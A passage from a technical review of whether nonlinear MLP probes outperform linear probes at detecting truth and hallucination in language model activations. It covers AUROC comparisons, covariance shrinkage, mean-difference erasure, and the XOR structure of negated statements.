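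Part of the loss may also come from how the study chose layers, because it compared the probes at the layer where the linear probe had scored best. With so few faithful answers, the linear probe's best score across about 30 layers is probably inflated by chance, and the MLP's score at that layer would not be inflated in the same way. The standard error for the linear probe on Mistral's Hindi answers is about 0.04, even with more than 2,000 answers, because the rarer class limits the precision. The loss of 0.057 could therefore be mostly noise, but noise is a much less plausible explanation for the loss of 0.194 on Hinglish.

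### Which tests could detect a gain of 0.01

The table below shows the gaps alongside the approximate standard error of a single AUROC. For *How Context Shapes Truth*, the number of test items is the number of prompts before removing those where the model ignored its instructions.

| Study and data | Hidden units in the MLP | Test items | MLP minus linear (AUROC) | Standard error of one AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
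| Aiersilan, TruthfulQA and FEVER | 256, 64 | 80 | −0.002 to +0.010 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Aiersilan, HaluEval and synthetic | 256, 64 | 80 | 0 to +0.001 | under 0.01 |
| Haller and colleagues, True-False set | 256, 128, 64 | 6,084 | at most about +0.02 | 0.003 |
| Mishra and colleagues, new questions | 128 | 200 | +0.037 on average | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Mishra and colleagues, earlier test | 128 | 200 or 1,000 | +0.023 on average | 0.01 to 0.03 |
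| *How Context Shapes Truth* | not stated | about 200 to 700 | MLP less accurate | not reported |
| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, English | 64 | 1,190 | +0.001 to +0.030 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Hindi and Hinglish | 64 | about 2,200 | −0.194 to +0.006 | up to 0.06 |

On supplied statements, only Haller and colleagues had enough test data to detect a gain of 0.01 with one model and one dataset, whatever the correlation between the probes' scores, but theirs is also the only comparison without exact published scores. Of the other test sets, the English answers in the code-mixing study come closest, but they would be enough only if the two probes' scores were very strongly correlated. Mishra and colleagues could not have detected such a gain for a single model and style. If studies published each probe's score for every test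 statement, readers could calculate the error in the gap between the probes directly.

The training sets are also small, which makes it hard for an MLP to show an advantage. A flat boundary can fit almost any labelling of a training set with fewer than about two examples per coordinate. Aiersilan had 280 examples for activations with about 4,000 coordinates, and Mishra and colleagues had 800 for activations with 2,304 to 4,096. Haller and colleagues used roughly 5,070 statements in each training run, which is still well below twice the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B. If a flat boundary fits every training example, the examples contain little evidence that a curved one would be better. A hidden layer might therefore add more with tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled statements, but none of these five studies trained on that many.

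## How much of the signal is a difference in averages

Unlike Haller and colleagues, Lee and colleagues published exact scores for their large test of linear probes and MLPs. They used three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets, for nine conditions in all:

- 4,135 answers to TruthfulQA questions
- 20,000 replies from the dialogue part of HaluEval
- 5,848 replies from FaithDial, a set of conversations in which each reply should stick to a given source

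The datasets pair right answers with wrong ones, and the model only reads them. Lee and colleagues took the activation at the last token, rescaled every coordinate, and trained and tested the probes using five-fold cross-validation. They report results at the layer where logistic regression did best, which slightly favours the linear probes.

### From one direction to all of them

Lee and colleagues wanted to know how much of what a probe detects is just the difference between two average activations. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the nine conditions:

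| Probe | AUROC | Equivalent distance g |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 | 1.4 |
| Partial least squares, two directions | 0.910 | 1.9 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 | 2.0 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 | 2.1 |
| Partial least squares, five directions | 0.941 | 2.2 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.952 | 2.4 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 0.952 | 2.4 |

Partial least squares finds directions one at a time by their covariance with the label, and the first is the difference of means. The last column converts each AUROC into g, the distance between a probe's average scores for true and false answers, measured in standard deviations. The conversion assumes that the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, so that AUROC = Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

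The difference of means alone accounts for 74% of the best linear probe's margin over chance (0.334 out of 0.452). The rest comes from weighting the coordinates better. The MLP, the only nonlinear probe in the table, does not improve on the best linear probe.

The 0.834 average is for the raw projection onto the difference of means, with no correction for covariance. The paper's table of results by condition misleadingly labels it "Fisher", after Fisher's linear discriminant, which is another name for LDA. A reader who took it for LDA would think LDA scores 0.118 below logistic regression, but LDA with shrinkage scores only 0.032 below it. The 0.834 may also depend on details of the setup. On TruthfulQA, the difference of means averages about 0.818 in this analysis but 0.893 in another of the paper's tables, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

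The difference of means also points in a different direction in each dataset. The average cosine similarity between datasets was 0.116, compared with 0.849 between two halves of TruthfulQA that cover different topics. Lee and colleagues think the datasets contain different types of hallucination. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a way of writing wrong answers, so probes that detected quirks of each dataset would produce the same numbers.

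### Why LDA needs shrinkage

LDA divides by an estimated covariance matrix, and a small sample distorts this estimate in a predictable way. Bhandari and colleagues explain the problem with a result about random matrices. Suppose activations have d coordinates and a true variance of 1 in every direction. In a sample of n examples, the estimated variances nevertheless spread out over a range from

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

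For Llama-3.1-8B on FaithDial, d is 4,096 and n is about 4,680, so the range would be 0.004 to 3.75. LDA would then give one direction about 240 times its proper weight and another about a quarter of it. TruthfulQA has only about 3,300 training examples, fewer than d, so the estimated matrix has no inverse.

Shrinkage replaces the estimate Σ̂ with a mixture:

Σ(α) = (1 − α)Σ̂ + αmI

Here m is the average variance of a coordinate and I is the identity matrix. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary LDA, and α = 1 gives the difference of means. With α = 0.1 and m = 1, the direction that had 240 times its proper weight gets only about 10 times its proper weight, while the weight of the high-variance direction hardly changes. A formula by Ledoit and Wolf computes α from the data and gives a larger value when the sample is noisier.

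Correcting for covariance can make a probe worse when the covariance estimate is noisy. Lee and colleagues give no score for LDA without shrinkage, but another of their experiments suggests that it would do badly. They fitted logistic regression to "whitened" activations, which are transformed so that their estimated covariance is the identity matrix, and its AUROC fell to 0.790. On whitened activations, logistic regression roughly follows the difference of means. This direction corresponds to Σ̂⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) in the original coordinates, which is the LDA direction without shrinkage.

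Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the difference of means and penalised logistic regression (0.086 out of 0.118). This mostly measures the benefit of correcting for covariance at all, which the difference of means doesn't attempt. Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal looks complex mainly because covariance is hard to estimate, not because the signal is nonlinear, but the 73% doesn't test nonlinearity because both ends of the gap are linear probes. Bhandari and colleagues describe the result as closing most of the gap between linear and nonlinear probes, but Lee and colleagues found no such gap.

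Bhandari and colleagues tested whether poor covariance estimates could explain their MLP's lead. With 1.22 million training examples for Llama-3.2-3B, the estimated variances in the calculation above range only from 0.90 to 1.10. Ledoit and Wolf's formula set α below 0.0001, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.001. Choosing α on validation data instead raised AUROC by at most 0.010. Estimation error therefore explains very little of the MLP's lead when LDA has this much data, although their XOR-type labels are a special case.

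It is less clear why logistic regression beat shrinkage LDA by 0.032 in Lee and colleagues' tests. They suggest the reason is that the activations are not Gaussian, and statistical tests rejected a Gaussian distribution in all nine conditions. The choice of α could also contribute, because Ledoit and Wolf's formula minimises error in the covariance matrix rather than classification error. For Bhandari and colleagues' Llama model, the α that gave the best ranking of validation answers was over a hundred times larger than the formula's.

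### Two MLPs with different results

Lee and colleagues trained two MLPs on the same layers. One has a single hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and the other is their version of SAPLMA.

| Dataset | Model | Logistic regression | MLP, 256 units | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 0.937 | 0.938 | 0.902 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.910 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.913 |
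| HaluEval | Llama | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| HaluEval | Mistral | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.929 |
| HaluEval | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.935 |
| FaithDial | Llama | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.913 |
| FaithDial | Mistral | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.918 |
| FaithDial | Qwen | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.924 |
| Average | | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.919 |

The 256-unit MLP never differs from logistic regression by more than 0.002. If the classes are balanced, the standard error of a single AUROC is roughly 0.001 on HaluEval, 0.003 on FaithDial and 0.004 on TruthfulQA, so a consistent gain of 0.01 would have been easy to see. (The real errors are somewhat larger, because several answers can belong to the same question.)

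HaluEval provides the strongest evidence. Its training sets contain 16,000 examples, or about four per coordinate, which is too many for a flat boundary to fit arbitrary labels. The MLP could therefore have scored higher if a curved boundary helped, but it scored 0.001 below logistic regression for all three models.

SAPLMA did worse than logistic regression in every condition, by 0.033 on average. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the boundary being linear and a nonlinear probe being unnecessary, but their other MLP is also nonlinear and it matched logistic regression. Since an MLP can copy any linear probe, a large shortfall must come from how the MLP was trained.

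The most likely cause is weaker protection against overfitting. The 256-unit MLP used dropout, which switches off a random 30% of the hidden units at each training step and makes it harder for the network to memorise chance patterns in the training data. The paper describes its SAPLMA network only as a "2-layer MLP", so readers cannot check whether it had any such protection. *OpenHalDet* uses early stopping, another protection against overfitting, for its version, so this choice varies between networks called SAPLMA.

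Other results in the paper show how much training choices matter. These are averages for instruction-tuned versions of the models, with each probe at its best layer and λ as the size of the penalty:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, λ = 1 | 0.935 |
| Logistic regression, λ = 1,000 | 0.957 |
| MLP on the top 64 principal components | 0.938 |
| MLP on all coordinates | 0.950 |

The MLP beats logistic regression by 0.015 when logistic regression uses a penalty of λ = 1, the default in the software library scikit-learn. The same MLP is 0.007 worse than logistic regression with λ = 1,000. A gain over logistic regression therefore means little unless the researchers tuned the penalty. A single MLP score is also only a lower limit on what a hidden layer can do with a set of activations.

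Lee and colleagues also report that logistic regression beat a range of more complicated detectors, including several they designed themselves. This adds little evidence against nonlinear structure, because most of these apply logistic regression to a reduced set of features and could lose just because the reduction discards information.

### Removing the difference of means

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the difference of means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, from every activation:

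h′ = h − δ(δ·h)/‖δ‖²

They computed δ from the training items alone. The AUROC of logistic regression without a penalty then fell from 0.928 to 0.499. They conclude that this direction is necessary for detection and cite the drop as evidence that the difference is not an artefact of the datasets.

However, logistic regression had to collapse. After the subtraction, the difference between the two class averages on the training data is

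δ − δ(δ·δ)/‖δ‖² = 0

As explained earlier, the weights of a trained logistic regression probe satisfy λw = (sum over i of (tᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ), where tᵢ is the label and pᵢ the predicted probability. Suppose w = 0. The best offset b then makes every pᵢ equal to q, the share of true statements, and for n statements the sum becomes

(sum over i of (tᵢ − q)hᵢ) = nq(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)

When the class averages are equal, this is zero, so w = 0 satisfies the condition. The loss is convex, so no other weights can do better. The best logistic regression probe therefore gives every statement the same score, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. This holds with or without a penalty, and whether or not δ is related to truth.

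The measured values range from 0.490 to 0.506, probably because training stops slightly short of w = 0, and even tiny leftover weights produce a ranking.

The collapse also doesn't mean that δ contains the whole signal. In the earlier example with famous and obscure cities, a probe that used only δ had an AUROC of 0.754, against 0.998 for LDA. Removing δ leaves only the city's fame, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. Removing the LDA direction instead leaves an AUROC of 0.556, because the class averages still differ slightly.

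*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar contrast in real models. In Mistral-7B, a method designed to erase all linear information removed a single direction and reduced the AUROC for correct answers from 0.918 to 0.498. With another method, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its weight vector, the AUROC was still 0.72 after 32 rounds.

### The general theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that this holds well beyond logistic regression. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same average activation. The "if" part uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. When the classes share an average activation, a linear predictor has the same average score in each class, so it does no better than giving that score to every statement.

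Projecting out the difference of means meets this condition. LEACE, the method the paper is named after, also meets it while changing the activations as little as possible.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of privacy in image data, point out that the theorem is about losses, not AUROC. Suppose an activation has one coordinate, which is 1 for 90% of true statements and −9 for the rest. For false statements, it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, but ranking the statements by this coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.81. The collapse therefore proves only that training with a convex loss cannot find linear information, some of which may remain.

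An MLP can also use information that no linear probe can. Suppose two independent Gaussian coordinates, h₁ and h₂, have a mean of zero for both true and false statements. For true statements, h₁ has a standard deviation of 2 and h₂ has a standard deviation of 1. For false statements, these are swapped. Any weighted sum of the two coordinates has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But h₁² − h₂² tends to be larger for true statements, and has an AUROC of 0.8. An MLP with four hidden units can do almost as well by computing |h₁| − |h₂|, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

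Lee and colleagues argue that the two classes differ in their averages and not in their covariances, because the largest eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices have a correlation above 0.96. But covariances with the same eigenvalues can still differ, because eigenvalues measure how much activations vary along a matrix's main axes, not where those axes point. In the example just given, both classes have eigenvalues of 4 and 1, yet a nonlinear probe separates them fairly well. Lee and colleagues also built a detector from the 20 directions in which the covariances differ most, and it reached 0.834. But the detector applied logistic regression to those directions, so it could not use a difference in variance either.

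### The missing experiment

The obvious test is to remove the difference of means and then train an MLP on what is left, but no published study appears to have done this with truth labels. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) comes close, but it used only linear probes. It applied LEACE to activations of Llama-3.3-70B to erase truth for some kinds of statement, such as logical or fictional ones, and then tested probes trained on other kinds. The probes fell to chance on the erased kinds but remained almost perfect on the kind they had trained on. The theorem makes the fall unsurprising, but the continued success shows that truth in one kind of statement has linear directions that other kinds don't share.

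Information can survive this kind of removal, as He and colleagues show with chest X-rays. They used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube from numerical representations of the X-rays, but a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same could happen with truth if, for example, the direction from false to true were reversed for negated statements, so that the differences for negated and other statements cancelled out in the overall averages.

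If an MLP scored well above 0.5 after the removal, the activations would contain nonlinear information about truth, but that information might still be useless in practice. Lee and colleagues' 256-unit MLP used the complete activations and did no better than logistic regression, so any nonlinear information in them must largely duplicate the linear signal, be very weak, or be too hard to learn from 3,300 to 16,000 examples.

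## Negated statements and labels that depend on two features

Negated statements are a natural test of whether a multilayer perceptron can outperform a linear probe. For example, "Riga is not in Latvia" is false, while "Riga is not in Peru" is true. A statement is true if either the claim without "not" is correct or the statement contains "not", but not both. Truth is therefore an XOR of fact and polarity, and no linear probe can compute an XOR from its two inputs alone.

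The XOR becomes a product if the features take the values +1 and −1. Let f be +1 if the fact holds and −1 if it doesn't, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The truth label is then τ = fp. Since p² = 1, we also have f = τp.

### The two-direction model

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, describe the activation of a simple statement as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P + noise

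Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G separates true from false statements the same way whether they are affirmative or negated. The second truth direction, t_P, flips sign when the statement is negated. True and false affirmative statements therefore separate along t_A = t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_N = t_G − t_P.

Papers often call t_P the polarity direction, which is slightly misleading. Since τp = f, t_P encodes whether the mentioned fact holds, while μ encodes whether the statement contains "not". An activation that fits the model with both directions encodes whether the fact holds, the statement's polarity, and the XOR of the two.

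Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first is τ, so t_G = (1, 0, 0). The second is 1.5 times τp, so t_P = (0, 1.5, 0). The third is the polarity p. The last two columns give the scores of two difference-of-means probes, halved for simplicity:

| Statement | Activation | Trained on affirmative statements | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia (true) | (1, 1.5, 1) | 3.25 | 1 |
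| Riga is in Peru (false) | (−1, −1.5, 1) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Riga is not in Latvia (false) | (−1, 1.5, −1) | 1.25 | −1 |
| Riga is not in Peru (true) | (1, −1.5, −1) | −1.25 | 1 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements has weights (1, 1.5, 0) and misclassifies both negated statements. Training on both affirmative and negated statements reduces the second weight to zero, and the resulting linear probe, with weights (1, 0, 0), classifies all four statements correctly.

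In general, the part of the affirmative probe's score that depends on a negated statement's truth is

τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements ranks false negated statements above true ones whenever t_P is longer than t_G. An MLP trained on the same data can fail in the same way, because that data includes no negated statements. This may be why SAPLMA did worse than chance on negated facts despite its three hidden layers.

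### When a hidden layer is necessary

A probe's failure on negated statements does not by itself show that it needs a hidden layer. The two-direction model allows three situations:

- If t_P is zero, one truth direction serves both polarities. A linear probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones.
- If t_G and t_P are both nonzero, the two polarities have different truth directions. A linear probe trained on one polarity may fail on the other, but training on both lets it find t_G.
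- If t_G is zero, the activation contains the fact and the polarity but not their XOR. Linear probes stay at chance even when they train on both polarities, and only a nonlinear probe such as an MLP can recover the truth.

Deleting the first coordinate from the Riga example gives the case where t_G is zero. The two true statements then lie at opposite corners of a rectangle, which is the XOR pattern again.

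Removing the difference of means would have the same effect. In a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements at each polarity, the difference of means is 2t_G. Removing it leaves the fact and the polarity in the activations, so an MLP could still use them to classify statements as true or false, even if it had no advantage over a linear probe on the complete activations.

### Measuring the two directions

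Bürger and colleagues found both directions in several models, including LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B. They built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which projects each activation onto t_G and onto a direction that detects negation, then applies logistic regression to the two projections. TTPD is still a linear probe, and it classified simple statements with 94% accuracy.

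Bürger and colleagues also tested TTPD on lies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote in 52 role-play scenarios. TTPD was 95% accurate (±2), compared with 79% (±8) for logistic regression and 73% (±12) for CCS. All three methods are linear, so the 16-point improvement over logistic regression comes from a better choice of direction. They did not compare TTPD with an MLP, and they concede that t_G may be a combination of more basic features, in which case it could fail on text unlike their training statements.

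*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured the effect of negation in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it usually scored false negated statements higher than true ones. The general direction t_G reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

The cosine similarity between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If these two vectors are about equally long, the model above gives

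cos(t_A, t_N) = (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²)

This makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G, close to the ratio in the Riga example. So a linear probe can succeed on negated statements even in a layer where the fact is more prominent than the truth of the statement.

The balance between t_G and t_P changes with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 0.33, and by the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, these shares imply a cosine between t_A and t_N of about −0.58 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12. This pattern fits Marks and Tegmark's observation that the directions for city statements and their negations were roughly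 at right angles at one layer.

Judging by the shares, the model seems to represent the fact before it combines it with the negation. An MLP trained on both polarities would therefore be most likely to outperform a linear probe at the early layers, although t_G is already present at layer 7. In the later layers of a large model, the MLP may have no advantage. *Social Priors* (2026) found that t_G in Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and the same among negated ones.

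### Linear probes and an MLP on negation

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with hidden layers of 512, 128 and 64 units alongside three linear probes (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and the difference of means). They trained each probe on affirmative statements about one of six topics, such as cities or chemical symbols, and tested it on the negated versions of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

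| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The differences between the four probes were negligible from Llama-2-13B-chat upward. Bao and colleagues conclude that the language model matters more than the probe's design, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to attribute failures on negation to the probes.

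The results support the first conclusion, but 0.5 is a very low threshold for success, and the exact scores appear only in plots. The failures in Llama-2-7B also don't show that the model lacks a general truth direction, because a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails whenever t_P is longer than t_G, even if t_G would classify both polarities well.

No probe in this test was trained on negated statements, so the test provides little evidence about whether a hidden layer helps with the XOR. Bao and colleagues trained all four probes on affirmative and negated statements together for other tests, but they report no scores for negated statements after that training.

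Those other tests included pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All four probes of Llama-3.1-8B did better than chance on both kinds, and they scored higher on "and" statements for three topics. Joined statements are in principle easier than negation, because a linear probe can compute AND and OR from two features. On questions from MMLU and TriviaQA, the support vector machine had the best AUROC and the best-calibrated probabilities, so the MLP again had no advantage.

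Bao and colleagues also checked whether their probes could create a truth signal by themselves. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs were 0.50 for logistic regression, 0.52 for the MLP, 0.58 for the difference of means and 0.50 for the support vector machine. With the model's real weights, all four reached 1.0. The signal therefore comes from what the language model learned.

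### Why more dimensions do not imply a curved boundary

Some studies describe truth as occupying several dimensions, which can sound like an argument for an MLP. *The Confidence Manifold*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, used partial least squares to find the directions in each model that best predict whether a TruthfulQA answer is correct. They then trained linear probes on the first few of these directions. The AUROCs for five of their 11 models were:

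| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 5 | 8 | 32 | All coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.887 | 0.914 | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.95 |

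Every model did best with between two and eight directions. Logistic regression on all coordinates still beat the best small set in nine of the 11 models, and by 0.035 on average over all 11, so the decline at 32 directions probably reflects overfitting by partial least squares, not a lack of information in the remaining directions. Cho and colleagues instead conclude that correctness occupies a space of two to eight dimensions and that further directions mostly add noise.

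In any case, a linear probe's boundary is flat, however many directions it uses.

Cho and colleagues tested nonlinear methods, though not an MLP, on the first eight directions. On average over nine models, a support vector machine with a curved boundary scored 0.014 below the linear probe, and a method that classifies each statement by its ten nearest training examples scored 0.011 below it. On Qwen2-7B, quadratic discriminant analysis, which gives each class its own covariance matrix, scored 0.921 against 0.910 for logistic regression. That gain is much smaller than the standard deviation across test folds, which was almost 0.04.

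These comparisons are biased against nonlinear methods because they first use partial least squares, which selects directions by their covariance with the label. When the label is the XOR of two features, neither feature covaries with it in a balanced dataset, so the selection could discard both before any nonlinear method is applied. The study also leaves negation for later work.

Vicidomini compared a full linear probe in 14 models with the single direction along which paired true and false statements differ most. On 250 pairs of factual statements per model, the full probe's AUROC was higher by 0.007 to 0.150, and by about 0.08 on average. Vicidomini takes this gap as a measure of how many dimensions truth occupies and argues that it shrinks within each model family as factual knowledge increases.

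Neither conclusion is certain. A full linear probe also scores statements along a single direction, and it can do better just by cancelling irrelevant variation, as LDA does. In two of the families, the model that scored higher for knowledge of the facts also had the larger gap. Gemma-2-2b scored 36% and had a gap of 0.098, while its instruction-tuned version scored 34% and had a gap of 0.007. In the Granite family, the gaps differed slightly.

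### Whether models store XORs themselves

A linear probe can handle negation only if the language model has already combined fact and polarity. Rohin Shah, who worked on Farquhar and colleagues' study of CCS, had suggested that models often store such combinations, XORs of their features, in a form that linear probes can read. Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, ran tests to disprove this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), but ended up agreeing with Shah.

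Marks put "Alice:" before half of 1,500 statements about cities and "Bob:" before the rest, then gave each statement's negation the same name as the original. Linear probes trained on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements for every XOR that Marks tried.

One of these was the XOR of truth and negation, which shows whether the mentioned fact holds. So LLaMA-2-13B stores both whether the statement is true and whether the underlying fact holds in linear form, as the two-direction model requires. Another was the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which has no obvious use. Memorising cities could not have helped predict this label, because a statement and its negation always have opposite labels.

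Marks then subtracted the average activation of each polarity, so that no linear probe could detect whether the word "not" was present. Linear probes could still detect XORs that involved this feature.

Marks also repeated the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and the results were evidence against the idea that any large network would produce these XORs by chance. Marks thinks the most likely explanation is that the model computes many features that partly track the AND of two others. A linear probe can combine these with the two original features to get their XOR. A commenter on the post suggested that the model may represent one feature slightly differently when the other is present. If "Alice" adds the vector u + εp, where p is the polarity and ε is a small vector, and "Bob" subtracts it, then the activation contains the product of speaker and polarity along ε, without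 the model needing a separate step to compute their XOR.

Storing the XOR of two yes-or-no features would let later layers use any "true" or "false" labeling of the features' four combinations. There are 16 such labelings. As another commenter pointed out, a linear rule can produce at most 14 of them if the four combinations lie in a plane. Adding a third dimension for the XOR makes all 16 possible.

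But a model cannot do this cleanly for every pair of features, because a hundred features form 4,950 pairs, which would nearly use up the 5,120 coordinates of LLaMA-2-13B. The result was also weaker in at least one test, where a commenter combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model and got over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR.

These XORs also seem to be weaker than the features they combine. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components, while their XOR was visible only from the sixth onward. This weakness probably explains why Marks's truth probe, trained on Alice's statements, worked on Bob's. By the same formula as for negation, an XOR of truth and speaker as strong as truth would have reduced the probe to chance on Bob's statements. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was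 worse.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) found a similar difference in a small artificial network. Linear readouts could recover both an input feature and its XOR with another, but the XOR needed larger weights. The sum of squared weights was 46 for the feature and 267 for the XOR, so a penalty on that sum would be almost six times as large for the XOR probe.

An MLP might beat a linear probe even when the model stores the XOR linearly. If the XOR is weak and its two inputs are strong, a heavily penalised linear probe may miss it, while an MLP can compute it from the inputs. On XOR labels, linear probes did better than MLPs in *How Context Shapes Truth*, but Bhandari and colleagues found a clear advantage for the MLP.

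## Where MLPs win on the model's own answers

MLPs had their clearest advantage in a study by Bhandari and colleagues, in which three chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answered trivia questions. The MLPs beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC. When models are given statements instead, the gain is usually smaller than the 0.037 that Mishra and colleagues found on medical answers. But the kind of labels used in the trivia study favours MLPs, so the larger gain there may come from the task and not from how the models store correctness.

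### Predicting whether "True" or "False" fits

Bhandari and colleagues designed their labels to block shortcuts. If a model's correct answers tend to be shorter than its wrong ones, for example, a probe can score well by measuring length. That is why their probe has to predict whether an appended "True" or "False" fits the answer:

| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
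| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

Every answer in the test sets appears once with each appended word, so half of its labels are 1, and its length and style don't predict the label. The appended word alone doesn't predict it either.

The training data come from 20,000 TriviaQA questions, with 32 sampled answers to each. After balancing, there were 643,000 examples for Gemma-2-2b-it and 1.22 million each for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The MLP has hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units and takes the activation at the appended word as input. The test set has 2,000 other questions, with at most one correct and one wrong answer to each.

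| Model | Best linear probe (LDA) | MLP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.711 | 0.759 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.610 | 0.687 | +0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.632 | 0.732 | +0.100 |

Each test set has more than 5,000 examples, so the standard error of one AUROC is about 0.007. Chance cannot explain gains of this size. LDA also used all the training data here, because limiting it to 20,000 examples had exaggerated the MLP's lead.

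Bhandari and colleagues tuned the MLP more than the other probes, searching over 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size at every layer but giving logistic regression one fixed penalty. Logistic regression scored 0.03 to 0.04 below LDA on the validation questions. With hundreds of examples per coordinate and a weak signal, the two methods should give nearly the same results, so the logistic regression probably wasn't fitted well. But the baseline in the table is LDA, which hardly improved with tuning, so unequal tuning probably explains only a small part of the MLP's gain.

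### What the MLP may be computing

The label is an XOR of correctness and the appended word, with 1 for agreement. Write t = +1 for "True" and t = −1 for "False". Suppose the activation also has a coordinate x, between −1 and 1, that tends to be positive after correct answers and negative after wrong ones. Both features are then linear, and an MLP can combine them:

|x + t| − |x − t| = 2xt

This takes four ReLU units. The score is 2x after "True", which is high for answers that look correct, and −2x after "False", which is high for answers that look wrong. If x separates correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 and behaves symmetrically for the two classes, this MLP also gets 0.76 on the agreement label, while a linear probe given only x and t gets 0.5.

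An MLP can therefore beat a linear probe by a wide margin even if the language model stores correctness in a perfectly linear way. LDA scored above 0.5, so the models must already combine the answer and the appended word to some extent, and the MLP may only be completing that combination. Bhandari and colleagues say they have not checked whether their MLPs do this.

In another experiment, they reduced the Gemma activations to the directions with the largest singular values, chosen without using the labels, and trained new MLPs on the reduced activations. With only 64 directions, the MLP scored 0.719, slightly more than LDA scored with all 2,304 coordinates. This result fits the idea that the MLP multiplies a few prominent features, and the appended word is very likely one of them. A curved representation of correctness within those 64 directions would give the same result, though.

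If the MLP computes the agreement itself, the labels also protect much less against shortcuts. An MLP can combine the appended word with answer length as easily as with correctness. It can also use the question's difficulty, by predicting that "False" fits after a hard question and "True" doesn't.

Probes could gain quite a lot on this test by detecting how hard a question is. If all 32 answers to a question were correct, or all were wrong, the test set includes only one of them, and a probe can classify it just by detecting whether the question is easy or hard. Judging by the sizes of the test sets, such questions supply 52% of the answers for Gemma, 42% for Qwen and 28% for Llama. The MLP's scores fall in the same order (0.759, 0.732 and 0.687), and so do LDA's. Three models are too few to establish a link, but it would be easy to check by testing only on questions with both a correct and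 a wrong answer.

The size of the training set may also have contributed to the gain. These MLPs had hundreds of thousands of examples, perhaps enough to learn real nonlinear structure that went undetected in the smaller studies of supplied statements.

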